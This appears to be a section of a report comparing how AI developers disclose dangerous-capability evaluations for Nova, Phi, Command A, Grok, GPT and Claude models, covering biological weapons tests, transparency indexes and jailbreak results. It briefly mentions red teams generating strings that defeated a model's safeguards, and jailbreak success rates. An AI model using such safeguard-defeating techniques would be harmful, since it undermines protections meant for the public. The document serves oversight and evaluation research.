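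### The evaluation of Nova 2 Lite

Amazon's second framework report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), covers a smaller model. The model came out on 2 December 2025, according to the Irish research lab AIAL (*Nova 2 Lite*, 2026), and the report followed in January, 30 to 60 days later.

Nemesys ran a much larger study this time, with nearly 800 participants. It found the model below the overall weapons threshold but reported a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack plans. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. This is the clearest case in Amazon's documents of the company changing its safeguards because of a test. OpenAI and Anthropic might now miss such a finding, since both have removed radiological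 weapons from their main thresholds.

The evaluation doesn't give the size of the improvement or the study design, so readers can't judge how near the model came to the threshold. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't enable "material uplift for weaponization". This conclusion depends heavily on the difference between "meaningful" and "material", which they don't explain.

They also added the Virology Capabilities Test, on which Nova 2 Lite scored 29%, Premier 30% and experts 22%. Premier's score was missing from its own evaluation and did not appear until six months after its framework report, in a document about another model.

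Krishna and colleagues sometimes present Nova's failures at hacking as good conduct. In one challenge, the model gave a length as 4 bytes when the answer was 8, and never recovered the hidden text. From a series of such results, they conclude that Nova's abilities "naturally align with legitimate security education". But this arithmetic error is not a safeguard, since the next model may not make it.

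METR's role is clearer in this evaluation because Amazon printed METR's own statement. METR wrote that the model did not cross the threshold for automated AI research, and that it based this primarily on results Amazon had shared. Amazon had also given it information to help rule out severe under-elicitation. This was the only one of the evaluation's three conclusions that METR endorsed. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* acknowledges that METR had also given feedback on the framework. Neither evaluation's cyber section mentions an outside reviewer.

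Krishna and colleagues promised safety reports on other Nova models "as they are made generally available", so Amazon, like Google in early 2025, doesn't treat a preview release as a reason to publish. They also describe the Nova 2 Lite results as indicative of Nova Act, which runs on a custom version of the model. That is probably true for knowledge of pathogens, but one would want separate tests of an agent that can spend a customer's money.

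*Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the company was retiring most of its main Nova models, including Premier, to concentrate on a single frontier model. That appears to be Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon (2026) introduced on 1 December. If Amazon takes as long to publish a framework report for Ergo as it did for the Nova models, the report will appear a month or more after people began downloading the weights. Amazon added filters to Nova 2 Lite, but it won't be able to add them to downloaded copies of Ergo.

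### Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere

Microsoft's most detailed documents on its own language models cover the small, open-weight Phi series. The Phi-4 technical report of December 2024 has a short safety section with scores for harmful content and jailbreaks. Microsoft's internal red team spent two weeks attacking the model, posing as both ordinary and hostile users. It found several risky behaviors, which Microsoft then addressed with more safety training. The team also generated strings of text that defeated a Phi-3 model's safeguards, but these didn't work on Phi-4. The report includes no tests of whether the model can help with weapons or automate AI research.

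In August 2025, Microsoft put MAI-1-preview, a larger model that it trained itself, on a public site where people compare chatbots. It announced the model in a blog post and seems not to have published a card at the time. Microsoft's yearly Responsible AI Transparency Report, first published in May 2024, describes the company's policies, staff training and review procedures, including how it handles sensitive products in general, but doesn't give test results for individual models.

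For years, Microsoft's most prominent AI products ran on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI wrote the system cards. This helps explain gaps in Microsoft's own documentation, but it largely doesn't apply to Amazon, Mistral or Cohere. OpenAI's cards cover the models but not the filters, instructions and connected services that Microsoft adds.

Mistral's cards are mainly instructions for running its models. The card for one 2024 version of its small Mistral 7B model warns that it has no moderation mechanisms, which is useful to developers but isn't a test result. Mistral's January 2024 paper on Mixtral reports bias tests, including one on which Mixtral did better than Llama 2. Mistral seems to have published no dangerous-capability evaluations with its main models of 2024 and 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which dates from September 2025 or later, lists safety frameworks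 for Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere but not for Mistral.

Cohere released Command A in March 2025 with a card on the download page and followed it in April with a long technical report. *Command A* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2025) presents the model as "enterprise-ready" and treats safety mostly as a matter of what a business wants its software to say. Customers can choose a strict mode or a more permissive one that takes context into account. Documenting these modes makes sense for a bank or a hospital, but it doesn't address what the model could do for an attacker who downloads the weights, which Cohere made available for research. Cohere also put cards on the download pages of later models, such as Command A Reasoning in August 2025.

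| Model | Document at launch | Dangerous-capability results | Outside testers | Link to a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Premier, April 2025 | Technical report and model card | Yes, in July 2025 | Nemesys and METR | Yes, all three thresholds |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite, December 2025 | Service card | Yes, in January 2026 | Nemesys and METR | Yes, all three thresholds |
| Microsoft Phi-4, December 2024 | Technical report | None | None named; internal red team | None; the framework came later |
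| Microsoft MAI-1-preview, August 2025 | Blog post | None known | None known for safety | None known |
| Mistral's main models, 2024–2025 | Mostly download-page cards | None known | None known | No framework on METR's list |
| Cohere Command A, March 2025 | Download-page card; report in April | None known | None known | Framework exists; no threshold results known |

### Do the usual explanations hold up?

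The best excuse for a system card with little detail is that the model is well behind the frontier. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, and much stronger models were already free to download when Microsoft released it, so an expensive study of whether it could help build a weapon would have produced very little useful information. The Seoul text supports this excuse because it defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

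A company that advertises its models as "frontier" can't easily use the excuse that they fall short of the frontier when someone asks for the safety results. Amazon claimed "frontier intelligence" for the first Nova models and calls Ergo a frontier open-weight model. Yet Gupta reports in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's model and chip teams, described Ergo as "not quite as good" as the latest closed models. Both descriptions may be fair, since Amazon's label compares Ergo only with other downloadable models.

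A relative definition like Seoul's also fails to account for dangers that remain after better models come out, which an absolute threshold would cover. On Amazon's private set of software tasks, Ergo scored 65.4, well below Claude Opus 5.5 at 85.3 but above GPT-5.5 at 55.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 40.8. OpenAI had published a full card for GPT-5.5 in the spring. If that model's abilities needed careful documentation then, similar abilities in a model that anyone can copy still need it in December, even though a better model is available.

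Capability can't fully explain the difference in what these companies publish. Nova Premier was probably no stronger than Mistral's best models of 2025, but Amazon evaluated its capabilities in weapons, hacking and AI research, while Mistral published nothing similar. A more likely explanation is that Amazon had a framework with named thresholds, which gave its staff specific questions to answer.

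Selling to businesses is a weaker excuse for publishing less. All four companies sell largely to organisations, which can ask for documents under a confidentiality agreement, but outsiders can't know how much these customers receive. Customers mainly want to know whether the model will work as intended without causing problems, as the trash-bag example illustrates. Even if they receive a great deal, most of the people whom a biological weapon or a cyberattack would hurt are not customers and will never see the documents. The Seoul exception for sensitive details does not make disclosure to buyers a substitute for telling the public or governments.

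Staff numbers may partly explain what Mistral and Cohere publish, but not what Amazon and Microsoft do, since those are two of the largest companies in the world. Mamirov and colleagues point out that thorough documentation needs dedicated teams and cooperation between engineers, safety staff and publicists, which is a real burden for a small developer. Such a developer may well be unable to run a study with 800 participants, but it can run a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, since the questions are public and a computer can mark the answers. The Seoul commitments make no exception for small companies. In 2025 Mistral worked with outside consultants on a detailed study of the environmental footprint of its Large 2 model, so it seems to have had some capacity for this kind of work and to have used it on another subject.

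They also don't excuse a company because journalists aren't watching, though the lack of press attention may be the truest explanation. Mamirov and colleagues argue that documentation improves when outsiders can credibly evaluate it, and that developers now face little accountability for gaps. Amazon released Nova Premier five weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Amazon then took two to three months to publish dangerous-capability results, about as long as Google took to publish its longer report. Amazon seems to have received nothing like the letter lawmakers sent to Google, and it was slow again with Nova 2 Lite.

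## How much do the cards disclose, by outside measurements?

Outsiders have measured what AI developers disclose in several ways, and the results differ widely. For example, xAI is near the top of one ranking and tied for last in another. The most detailed assessment of reporting quality covers biological and chemical tests in three cards from 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave about half of the recommended details for at least one test, while Google never gave much more than a quarter.

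### A checklist for biological and chemical tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Most of them work at METR, SecureBio or the research group GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups and covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), but not red-teaming or trials with human participants.

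| Group | Criteria | What the card should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat the test concerns; which scores would rule the capability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring method; how the grading rules were written and checked. For human graders: who they were, how they worked, how often they agreed. For an automated grader: the underlying model, the process, any comparison with other graders |
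| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test; the elicitation techniques in detail |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or maximum scores; uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | With a human baseline: who took part, how they scored, how testers drew out their best work. Without one: the reason, and another point of comparison |
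| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion and its evidence; what results would have overturned it; forecasts for the near future; the time allowed for interpreting results before release; notable disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 normally apply to one test. A card earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion and half a point for meeting only a stated minimum. For the criterion on the number of questions, a card meets the minimum by stating how many the model answered. If the developer shortened an existing test, the card must also give the original length and explain how the developer chose the questions to earn full credit.

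McCaslin and colleagues count only what is in the card. If a benchmark's creators published human scores and the developer didn't repeat them, the card gets no credit. This penalizes companies that spread their evidence over several documents, but it reflects what someone reading only the card would learn. Developers can withhold dangerous or proprietary details without losing credit if an independent body has seen them and the card includes that body's statement.

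The standard measures only how fully developers report their tests, not whether the tests are well designed or the results justify the conclusions. A developer could run a badly designed test, describe it fully and get full marks.

### Three cards from 2025

Three of STREAM's creators then applied it to OpenAI's card for o3, Anthropic's card for Claude 4 and the longer card that Google released for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 27 June 2025 (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). They chose these cards partly because they were among the most detailed available, so the results probably overstate how much the industry discloses.

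Two of the researchers scored most tests independently, and all three then settled disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. Only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini card. They also let each company's safety team object before they finalised the scores. They published no overall score per card, but gave these results for individual tests:

| Card | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
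|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Repairing laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| OpenAI o3 | Long questions on biological threats | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude 4 | Laboratory biology skills (Anthropic's highest count) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology, and hazardous knowledge (Google's highest count) | 5 of 19 (26%) |

These percentages are generous because they count a partly met criterion the same as a fully met one. Across the three cards, 16 of the 23 criteria had at least one test that partly met them, and eight had at least one that fully met them. Each company could therefore have improved its card considerably by copying the others.

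No card met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three: sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have led to a different conclusion. Developers may leave out sample questions because the questions could contain dangerous information or end up in a model's training data. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI did in 2024. Publishing elicitation methods may help attackers or competitors, but leaving them out is probably the most important omission, since readers can't judge a low score without them. On the third point, Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain what combination of results would have changed its assessment of the risk.

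A missing detail can change the meaning of a score. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which helped create the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but OpenAI didn't warn readers in the card that the easier format might hide a difference.

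Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The results look much more concerning with this comparison, although the virology comparison is biased in Gemini's favour because the experts took the harder version of the test.

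These scores are about a year and a half old and cover one kind of test for one kind of risk. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had been getting more detailed over time.

### Which topics appear in the cards

Mamirov and colleagues, who counted 947 section names in AI documentation, also checked which subjects their 100 Hugging Face cards covered. They sorted the contents into 11 categories and judged whether each card covered each category in detail, only mentioned it or left it out.

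| Category | Share of cards that cover or mention it |
|---|---|
| Architecture, computing requirements, evaluation metrics | More than 90% each |
| Safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Bias and fairness | About 60% |
| Uses the model is not meant for | About 60% |
| Interpretability | About 20% |

Among the categories for which Mamirov and colleagues give figures, only interpretability (how well people can understand the model's internal workings) falls below 50%, though they write that safety-critical categories "often" do. Their stronger finding is that cards frequently mentioned safety, bias and limitations but rarely described them in detail.

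They also built an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models. It searches the web for material on each topic, and three language models vote on how complete it is. The whole exercise cost less than $3. Safety evaluations are worth 25 points out of 100, critical risks such as weapons and hacking 20, and training data 15. xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta scored about 80%, and smaller providers between 40% and 65%.

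Together, the models lost the most points on deception (148 of a possible 200, or 74%), hallucinations (124, or 62%) and child safety (116, or 58%). These topics rank highest partly because each is worth four points per model, whereas a topic worth one point, such as red-teaming results, could lose at most 50 in total.

The provider scores are less trustworthy than the study of the 100 cards. Mamirov and colleagues do not report comparing the automated scores with human ones, and they describe a framework of 23 subsections but list 36 in their table. Biological and other weapons count for five points and hacking for another five, so a company could publish nothing on either and still score 90. This may help explain why Microsoft scored high even though its Phi-4 report contained no tests of whether the model could help with weapons.

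### The Future of Life Institute's indicator

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* has an indicator for dangerous-capability evaluations. For one flagship model from each of nine developers, the institute's staff recorded what the documents disclosed about five risks: biology and chemistry, hacking, automated AI research, misalignment, and manipulation. They noted the developer's verdict and reasons, the tests it ran, some of the methods, and usually the page numbers.

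Those page numbers show how much space each developer gave to a risk:

| Model | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 pages | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Part of 1, plus 4 in the Gemini 3 Pro report | Part of 1, plus 3 | Part of 1, plus 3 |
| Muse Spark | 19 | 16 | 21, including misalignment |
| Grok 4.1 | 2, shared with hacking | 2, shared with biology | None |
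| DeepSeek V4, GLM-5, Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | None | None | None |

GLM-5's developer, Z.ai, published a score of 43.2% on a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities. The institute didn't count the score because Z.ai presented it as a measure of capability and didn't connect it to any risk assessment.

Expert reviewers grade the indicator only as part of a wider category called risk assessment, which also covers elicitation, trials with human participants, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for reporting flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and the other four an F. The reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator, so the three companies with a C+ may disclose different amounts. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests of automated AI research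 and misalignment. The institute judged Google's cards slightly less detailed than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

According to the notes, none of the nine developers reported a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helped people with dangerous tasks, though Anthropic had run such trials on the earlier Opus 4.6. The institute also found no mention of any developer commissioning independent experts to check its own safety evaluations. Amazon, whose tests METR had reviewed, wasn't among the nine.

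There are two reasons to treat the notes with caution. First, the institute assessed xAI on Grok 4.1, although it collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and xAI's more thorough card for Grok 4.20 was dated 7 April. Second, it credited Gemini 3.1 Pro with methods that Google had described only in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card referred readers to that report, but under STREAM's rule the details would not have counted.

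The third reason is that two assessments of the same card contradict each other. In its late 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute said that Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro included human and expert baselines for the biological and chemical tests. Reed and colleagues found no comparison with human experts there. Both cite the same web address for the card, so one of them is mistaken unless Google changed the file in between. Reed and colleagues are more likely to be right, because they checked each test separately and gave Google a chance to object.

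### Transparency about everything else

The broadest measurement shows that most of what developers keep secret has little to do with dangerous capabilities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. Only five are specifically about risks, with a few more on safeguards and thresholds. One of the five is relevant to late cards, because a company earns the point only if it evaluates risks before release and publishes the results at the same time as the model.

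Two people scored every company on every indicator and initially agreed 89.4% of the time, which is about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement was noticeably lower in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments.

Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by an average of 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average. The index therefore partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering the researchers. Seven companies prepared their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, Wan and colleagues searched public sources with the help of an AI agent. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found information the human searchers had overlooked, and for eight it missed information they had found. Even specialists searching carefully can evidently overlook scattered disclosures and conclude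 that they don't exist.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. The seven companies in the middle, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, scored between 26 and 46, mainly because they disclose little about how they build their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for training data, computing power and other resources. Anthropic's score covers Claude 4, whose card runs to about 120 pages. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. This matters for dangerous-capability scores too, because the answers may have been in the training data.

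The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. These figures don't measure the same thing, although Wan and colleagues conclude that earlier progress has deteriorated. Between 2024 and 2025, the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 and adapted the rest, often making them stricter. They also scored several companies for the first time. The 2024 rise was also partly due to a change in method that let companies publish new information in the reports they prepared for the index. Fourteen did so, but only half as many took part the following year.

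Comparing companies is more informative than comparing averages, because all the companies faced the same new questions. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral's fall may be partly due to its not submitting a report in 2025. Meta did submit one, so its fall probably reflects a real reduction in disclosure. This fits Meta's documentation, which was thinner for Llama 4 than for Llama 3. Some companies also withheld information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, which finished third, reported its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

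### Longer cards

Cards vary widely in length. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 has six pages, Meta's report on Muse Spark has about 160, and the joint card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 190. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, a post on the newsletter Free Systems, to see whether the most useful parts would fit on a trading card. Anthropic's were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest, for GPT-6 Astra, has 28,000 words by Free Systems' count, or about two hours' reading. The collection has since grown to 28 models from nine developers, but 16 of the models are from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is a poor sample of the industry.

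Campsie and colleagues think the cards' growing length makes models harder to compare. Developers often run different tests, and even when they run the same one, they may use different versions, tools or settings. A longer card can therefore contain many more results without giving readers much more to compare. When developers replace tests that have become too easy, the new results also can't be compared with those in earlier cards.

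A short card can be informative about its tests. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample answer for each criterion and found that many took only a few sentences, and their reporting template is three pages long. The number of questions, the version of the model and the size of the human comparison group would fit in a few lines. The Grok 4.6 card is much longer than the Grok 4.20 card but lacks the sabotage tests included in the latter.

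### Where the rankings agree and disagree

Length, coverage and quality of reporting are separate measures. For example, the three cards that Reed and colleagues examined, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all included some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, so their coverage of it is equal. But the quality of their reporting differs. Google gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals. A page count would not show these differences, since each of these details fits in a table cell.

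| Developer | Transparency Index, 2025 | Automated score by Mamirov and colleagues | Risk assessment grade, July 2026 | Pages on biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26–46 | About 80% | C+ | 11 |
| OpenAI | 26–46 | Not named among the leaders | C+ | 8 |
| Google | 26–46 | Not named among the leaders | C+ | Part of 1, plus 4 in an earlier report |
| Meta | 26–46 | About 80% | D+ | 19 |
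| xAI | 14 | About 80% | D- | 2 |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | 26–46 | Not named among the leaders | F | None |
| Mistral | Below 26 | Not named among the leaders | F | None |
| IBM | 95 | Not named among the leaders | Not assessed | – |

The rankings are most consistent for the developers at the top and bottom. Anthropic does reasonably well on every measure of safety disclosure, and Mistral does badly in every assessment that names it. The developers with no pages on biological and chemical risks also received failing grades for risk assessment.

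xAI's results differ the most. Wan and colleagues scored it on Grok 3, which seems never to have had a card, while Mamirov and colleagues also looked at Grok 4.1, whose card concentrates on refusals, jailbreaks and dual-use knowledge. The automated system gives those subjects heavy weight and asks whether the documentation covers them in detail. The institute's reviewers, grading Grok 4.1 itself, objected to the lack of data on automated AI research and to weak elicitation. Their D- is the better guide to what xAI had disclosed about that model's dangers, because a few scores on familiar benchmarks can cover a topic without showing what the model could do in determined hands.

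Google's ranking depends on whether information outside the card counts. It scored lowest of the three companies under STREAM, which counts only the card, but shared the top grade from the institute's reviewers, who could also consult the separate framework report. Meta devoted more pages to biology and chemistry than any other developer in the table, but its grade also depends on topics those pages don't cover, such as the missing tests for manipulation.

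DeepSeek did better than xAI on the Transparency Index, which gives credit for open weights and many other disclosures unrelated to danger, but xAI got the higher grade for risk assessment because it published at least some dangerous-capability results. Similarly, IBM's score of 95 on the index is helpful to a customer who wants to know where the training data came from, but a year earlier Wang and colleagues had not credited the company with reporting safety evaluations.

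## What do five cards of 2026 say about the same risks?

On a well-known virology test, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.6 score about three times as high as human experts, but their developers draw different conclusions about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI each placed their model at the lower of two danger levels, while SpaceXAI placed Grok 4.6 below its threshold. Jailbreak results are even harder to compare, because each company counts failures differently.

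The other two models in the comparison are Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Spark. Google has since released Gemini 4 Carbon, but Argon was the only Gemini 4 model on Google DeepMind's list of cards in November. The newest Muse Spark in Free Systems' collection is version 1.3, from September, but Meta's figures below come from its reports on the original version and 1.1.

### What the companies tested and concluded

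The table covers the evidence on Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.6. Google and Meta use different kinds of levels, which are described after the table.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels for biology and chemistry | CB-1 and CB-2 | High and Critical | FAIF thresholds, values not printed |
| Conclusion | CB-1, not CB-2 | High | Below the thresholds for dual-use knowledge |
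| Kinds of test | Automated tests; apparently also tests with experts and other participants | Separate sets for High and Critical, plus exploratory tests | Seven sets of questions or tasks, plus refusal tests |
| Examples of test size | 61 coding requests and 112 computer tasks, in tests of misuse | 21 experimental results, in one exploratory test | None given for biology or jailbreaks |
| Safeguards during tests | Extra product safeguards off in the misuse tests | Off for the expert red-teaming; several settings in SecureBio's tests | Off for most biology tests, on for jailbreaks |
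| Comparison | Mythos 5.1 and other Claude models | GPT-6 Astra; human experts in SecureBio's tests | Grok 4.5 |
| Outside testers | METR (AI research only) and Frontier Design | SecureBio, Sequitur Research and two pandemic scientists | Scale AI (radiological and nuclear refusals) |
| Jailbreaks | No critical-severity jailbreak found in cyber | Resistance fell, and OpenAI adjusted refusals | 0.04% to 3.9% of attacks succeeded, depending on the test |

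Anthropic's executive summary for Opus 5.5 gives its conclusion on biological and chemical weapons without scores. The conclusion relies mainly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had placed below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" three weeks earlier, so a mistake about Mythos 5.1 could also affect the conclusion about Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its changes, so Anthropic may have used a different standard for models it assessed before then.

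The threshold a model reaches doesn't fully determine its safeguards. In its Transparency Hub, a site that summarises its cards, Anthropic treats both Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 models. Sonnet scored close to Opus on three automated tests for that level, but Opus has broader safeguards, which also restrict some potentially beneficial biology research. Anthropic seems to have done this because Opus is well ahead of Sonnet on abilities related to novel weapons, though neither reaches CB-2.

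OpenAI divides its biology tests for GPT-6.2 into those for the High threshold, those for the Critical threshold, and "additional informational assessments". This helps readers see which results counted towards the rating. Mowshowitz found that scores on the High tests had fallen slightly since GPT-6 Astra, while scores on the Critical tests had risen slightly overall.

Some of the newer tests are harder to interpret. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, which is an advantage over public benchmarks, but the sample is small. If each prediction counted as right or wrong, a score of 70% would have a 95% margin of error of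 about 20 percentage points. OpenAI asks for probabilities, which should yield somewhat more information per question, though results from the same academic may resemble one another.

Sequitur Research, an outside group, used harmless organisms to test how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. OpenAI writes that it doesn't yet have an indicative threshold for this test, so readers can't tell what score would have been concerning.

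In another exercise, OpenAI published a conclusion without a score. Two leading pandemic scientists tried to draw sensitive information out of a version of the model with no biological safeguards, and judged that it "shows weakness" at thinking up new threats. OpenAI withheld their specific findings because publishing them could be dangerous, which is a good reason, and quoting the experts' verdict is better than paraphrasing it. The STREAM checklist makes a similar allowance for benchmarks.

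### Grok's scores

SpaceXAI reports many biology scores for Grok 4.6 but doesn't state the number of questions, a human baseline or a margin of error for any of these tests.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Practical laboratory skills, multiple choice | 71.1% | 80.7% |
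| Finding the main mistake in a laboratory procedure | 87.0% | 79.6% |
| Computational biology | 93.8% | 93.8% |

Outsiders can work out some of the missing numbers. Amazon's evaluation of Nova Premier lists 1,273 questions for the hazardous biology test, 408 for hazardous chemistry and 108 for laboratory procedures, and Grok's percentages fit those totals. If SpaceXAI used the same sets, Grok 4.6 got eight fewer questions right than Grok 4.5 on each of the chemistry and laboratory tests, and either drop could be due to chance.

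SpaceXAI writes that Grok 4.6 improved in general biological knowledge that isn't useful for weapons. The gain in practical laboratory skills supports this, but the score on laboratory procedures fell by more than seven points, and SpaceXAI doesn't comment on the fall.

Outsiders can't reconstruct the company's internal tests in the same way. One of them, Biosecurity VCT, combines questions the model should answer with questions it should refuse. Grok's score rose from 44.1% to 47.8%, which could mean that the model knows more, refuses more often when it should, or both. SpaceXAI nevertheless presents the test as a measure of dangerous knowledge.

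Grok 4.6 refused 100% of the dangerous requests in SpaceXAI's biological and chemical sets, compared with about 97% to 98% for Grok 4.5. Those sets also contain harmless requests, but SpaceXAI doesn't report how many of them the model refused, and a model that refused everything would also score 100%. For its hacking tests, SpaceXAI reports refusals of both dangerous and harmless requests, and Grok 4.6 refused none of the harmless ones.

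SpaceXAI and Anthropic also consider different users. SpaceXAI concludes that Grok 4.6 would give limited practical help to "an already-trained actor", while Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns someone with a basic technical background. A model could help that person a great deal and a trained specialist very little, so Grok 4.6 could be below SpaceXAI's threshold and still meet Anthropic's.

### Google's and Meta's levels

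Google documents Gemini 4 Argon in a card and the longer Safety & Security Report. Google's alert threshold is only an early warning, whereas Anthropic matches its safeguards to CB-1, the lower of its two levels. An alert from Google is therefore not equivalent to a CB-1 finding from Anthropic.

Meta considered the original Muse Spark high-risk for biological and chemical weapons without safeguards, and it also gives a rating with safeguards. Using two ratings separates what the model knows from what a customer can get out of it, a distinction that is easy to miss in a single rating such as OpenAI's High. Meta also compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models. Neither Anthropic's executive summary nor SpaceXAI's biology section compares results with other companies' models. SpaceXAI does so for hacking, using rivals' published scores without safeguards.

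### Can the virology scores be compared?

The Virology Capabilities Test allows the best available comparison, because three of the five models have recent results. SpaceXAI ran it on Grok, and SecureBio, which helped create the test, ran it on the other two.

| Model | Score | Run by | Refused questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | SpaceXAI | Treatment not explained |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, early version | About 61% | SecureBio | Excluded |
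| Claude Opus 5.5 | Close to GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | Excluded |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 58% | SecureBio | Excluded |
| Human experts | 21.6% | – | – |

The comparison between the Claude and GPT models is fairly reliable. SecureBio ran the full set of questions, including those with images, at least ten times. It also tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a revised version that is harder to solve with shortcuts, and the model again scored about 61%, which suggests that shortcuts don't explain the result.

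Even within SecureBio's results, small differences mean little. Four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra built on the same underlying model scored between about 59% and 62%, a spread as large as the improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The newer model did slightly better on a test about human pathogens and worse on two others, and SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological ability.

Grok's lead of about six points is much less certain. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, but SpaceXAI doesn't explain how it counts them. A model that refuses 10% of the questions and answers the rest with 61% accuracy scores 61% if the tester excludes refusals and 55% if the tester counts them as wrong. That difference is about as large as Grok's lead. If SpaceXAI counted refusals as wrong, Grok's lead would be larger than it looks.

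The question format matters even more, since o3's scores on the easier and harder versions differed by 15 points. SpaceXAI doesn't state which format it used for Grok 4.6.

Even with these uncertainties, all three models score far above the human experts. The Grok 4.6 card doesn't show this, because SpaceXAI left out the human baseline that xAI had included in the Grok 4.1 card. SpaceXAI accurately describes the rise from Grok 4.5's 65.5% to 67.4% as a "small VCT uptick", but it matters more that both scores are so high.

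### How hard did the testers try?

SpaceXAI ran the biology tests without its production safeguards, which removes one reason for a low score. But it reports the results only at the "high" setting for thinking effort, although Grok 4.6 also has an "xhigh" setting. In the same card, the higher setting raised the score on an electrical engineering test from 53% to 60%, but raised scores on two coding tests by only about one point. The effect on the biology scores could be small, but someone trying to misuse the model could choose the higher setting, so SpaceXAI should have tested it.

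OpenAI told the two pandemic scientists in its exercise to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialist knowledge might at an early stage. Their verdict is therefore useful evidence about beginners, but much weaker evidence about what an expert could get from the model with detailed questions and a lot of patience.

SecureBio chose its own methods for testing GPT-6.2 Astra, with suggestions from OpenAI on how to bring out the model's full ability. It got access on 26 October and delivered its first findings on 30 October. Those findings led OpenAI to supply a version with stronger trained-in refusals. SecureBio received updated versions on 6 November and had only seven days to examine them before submitting its final report. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

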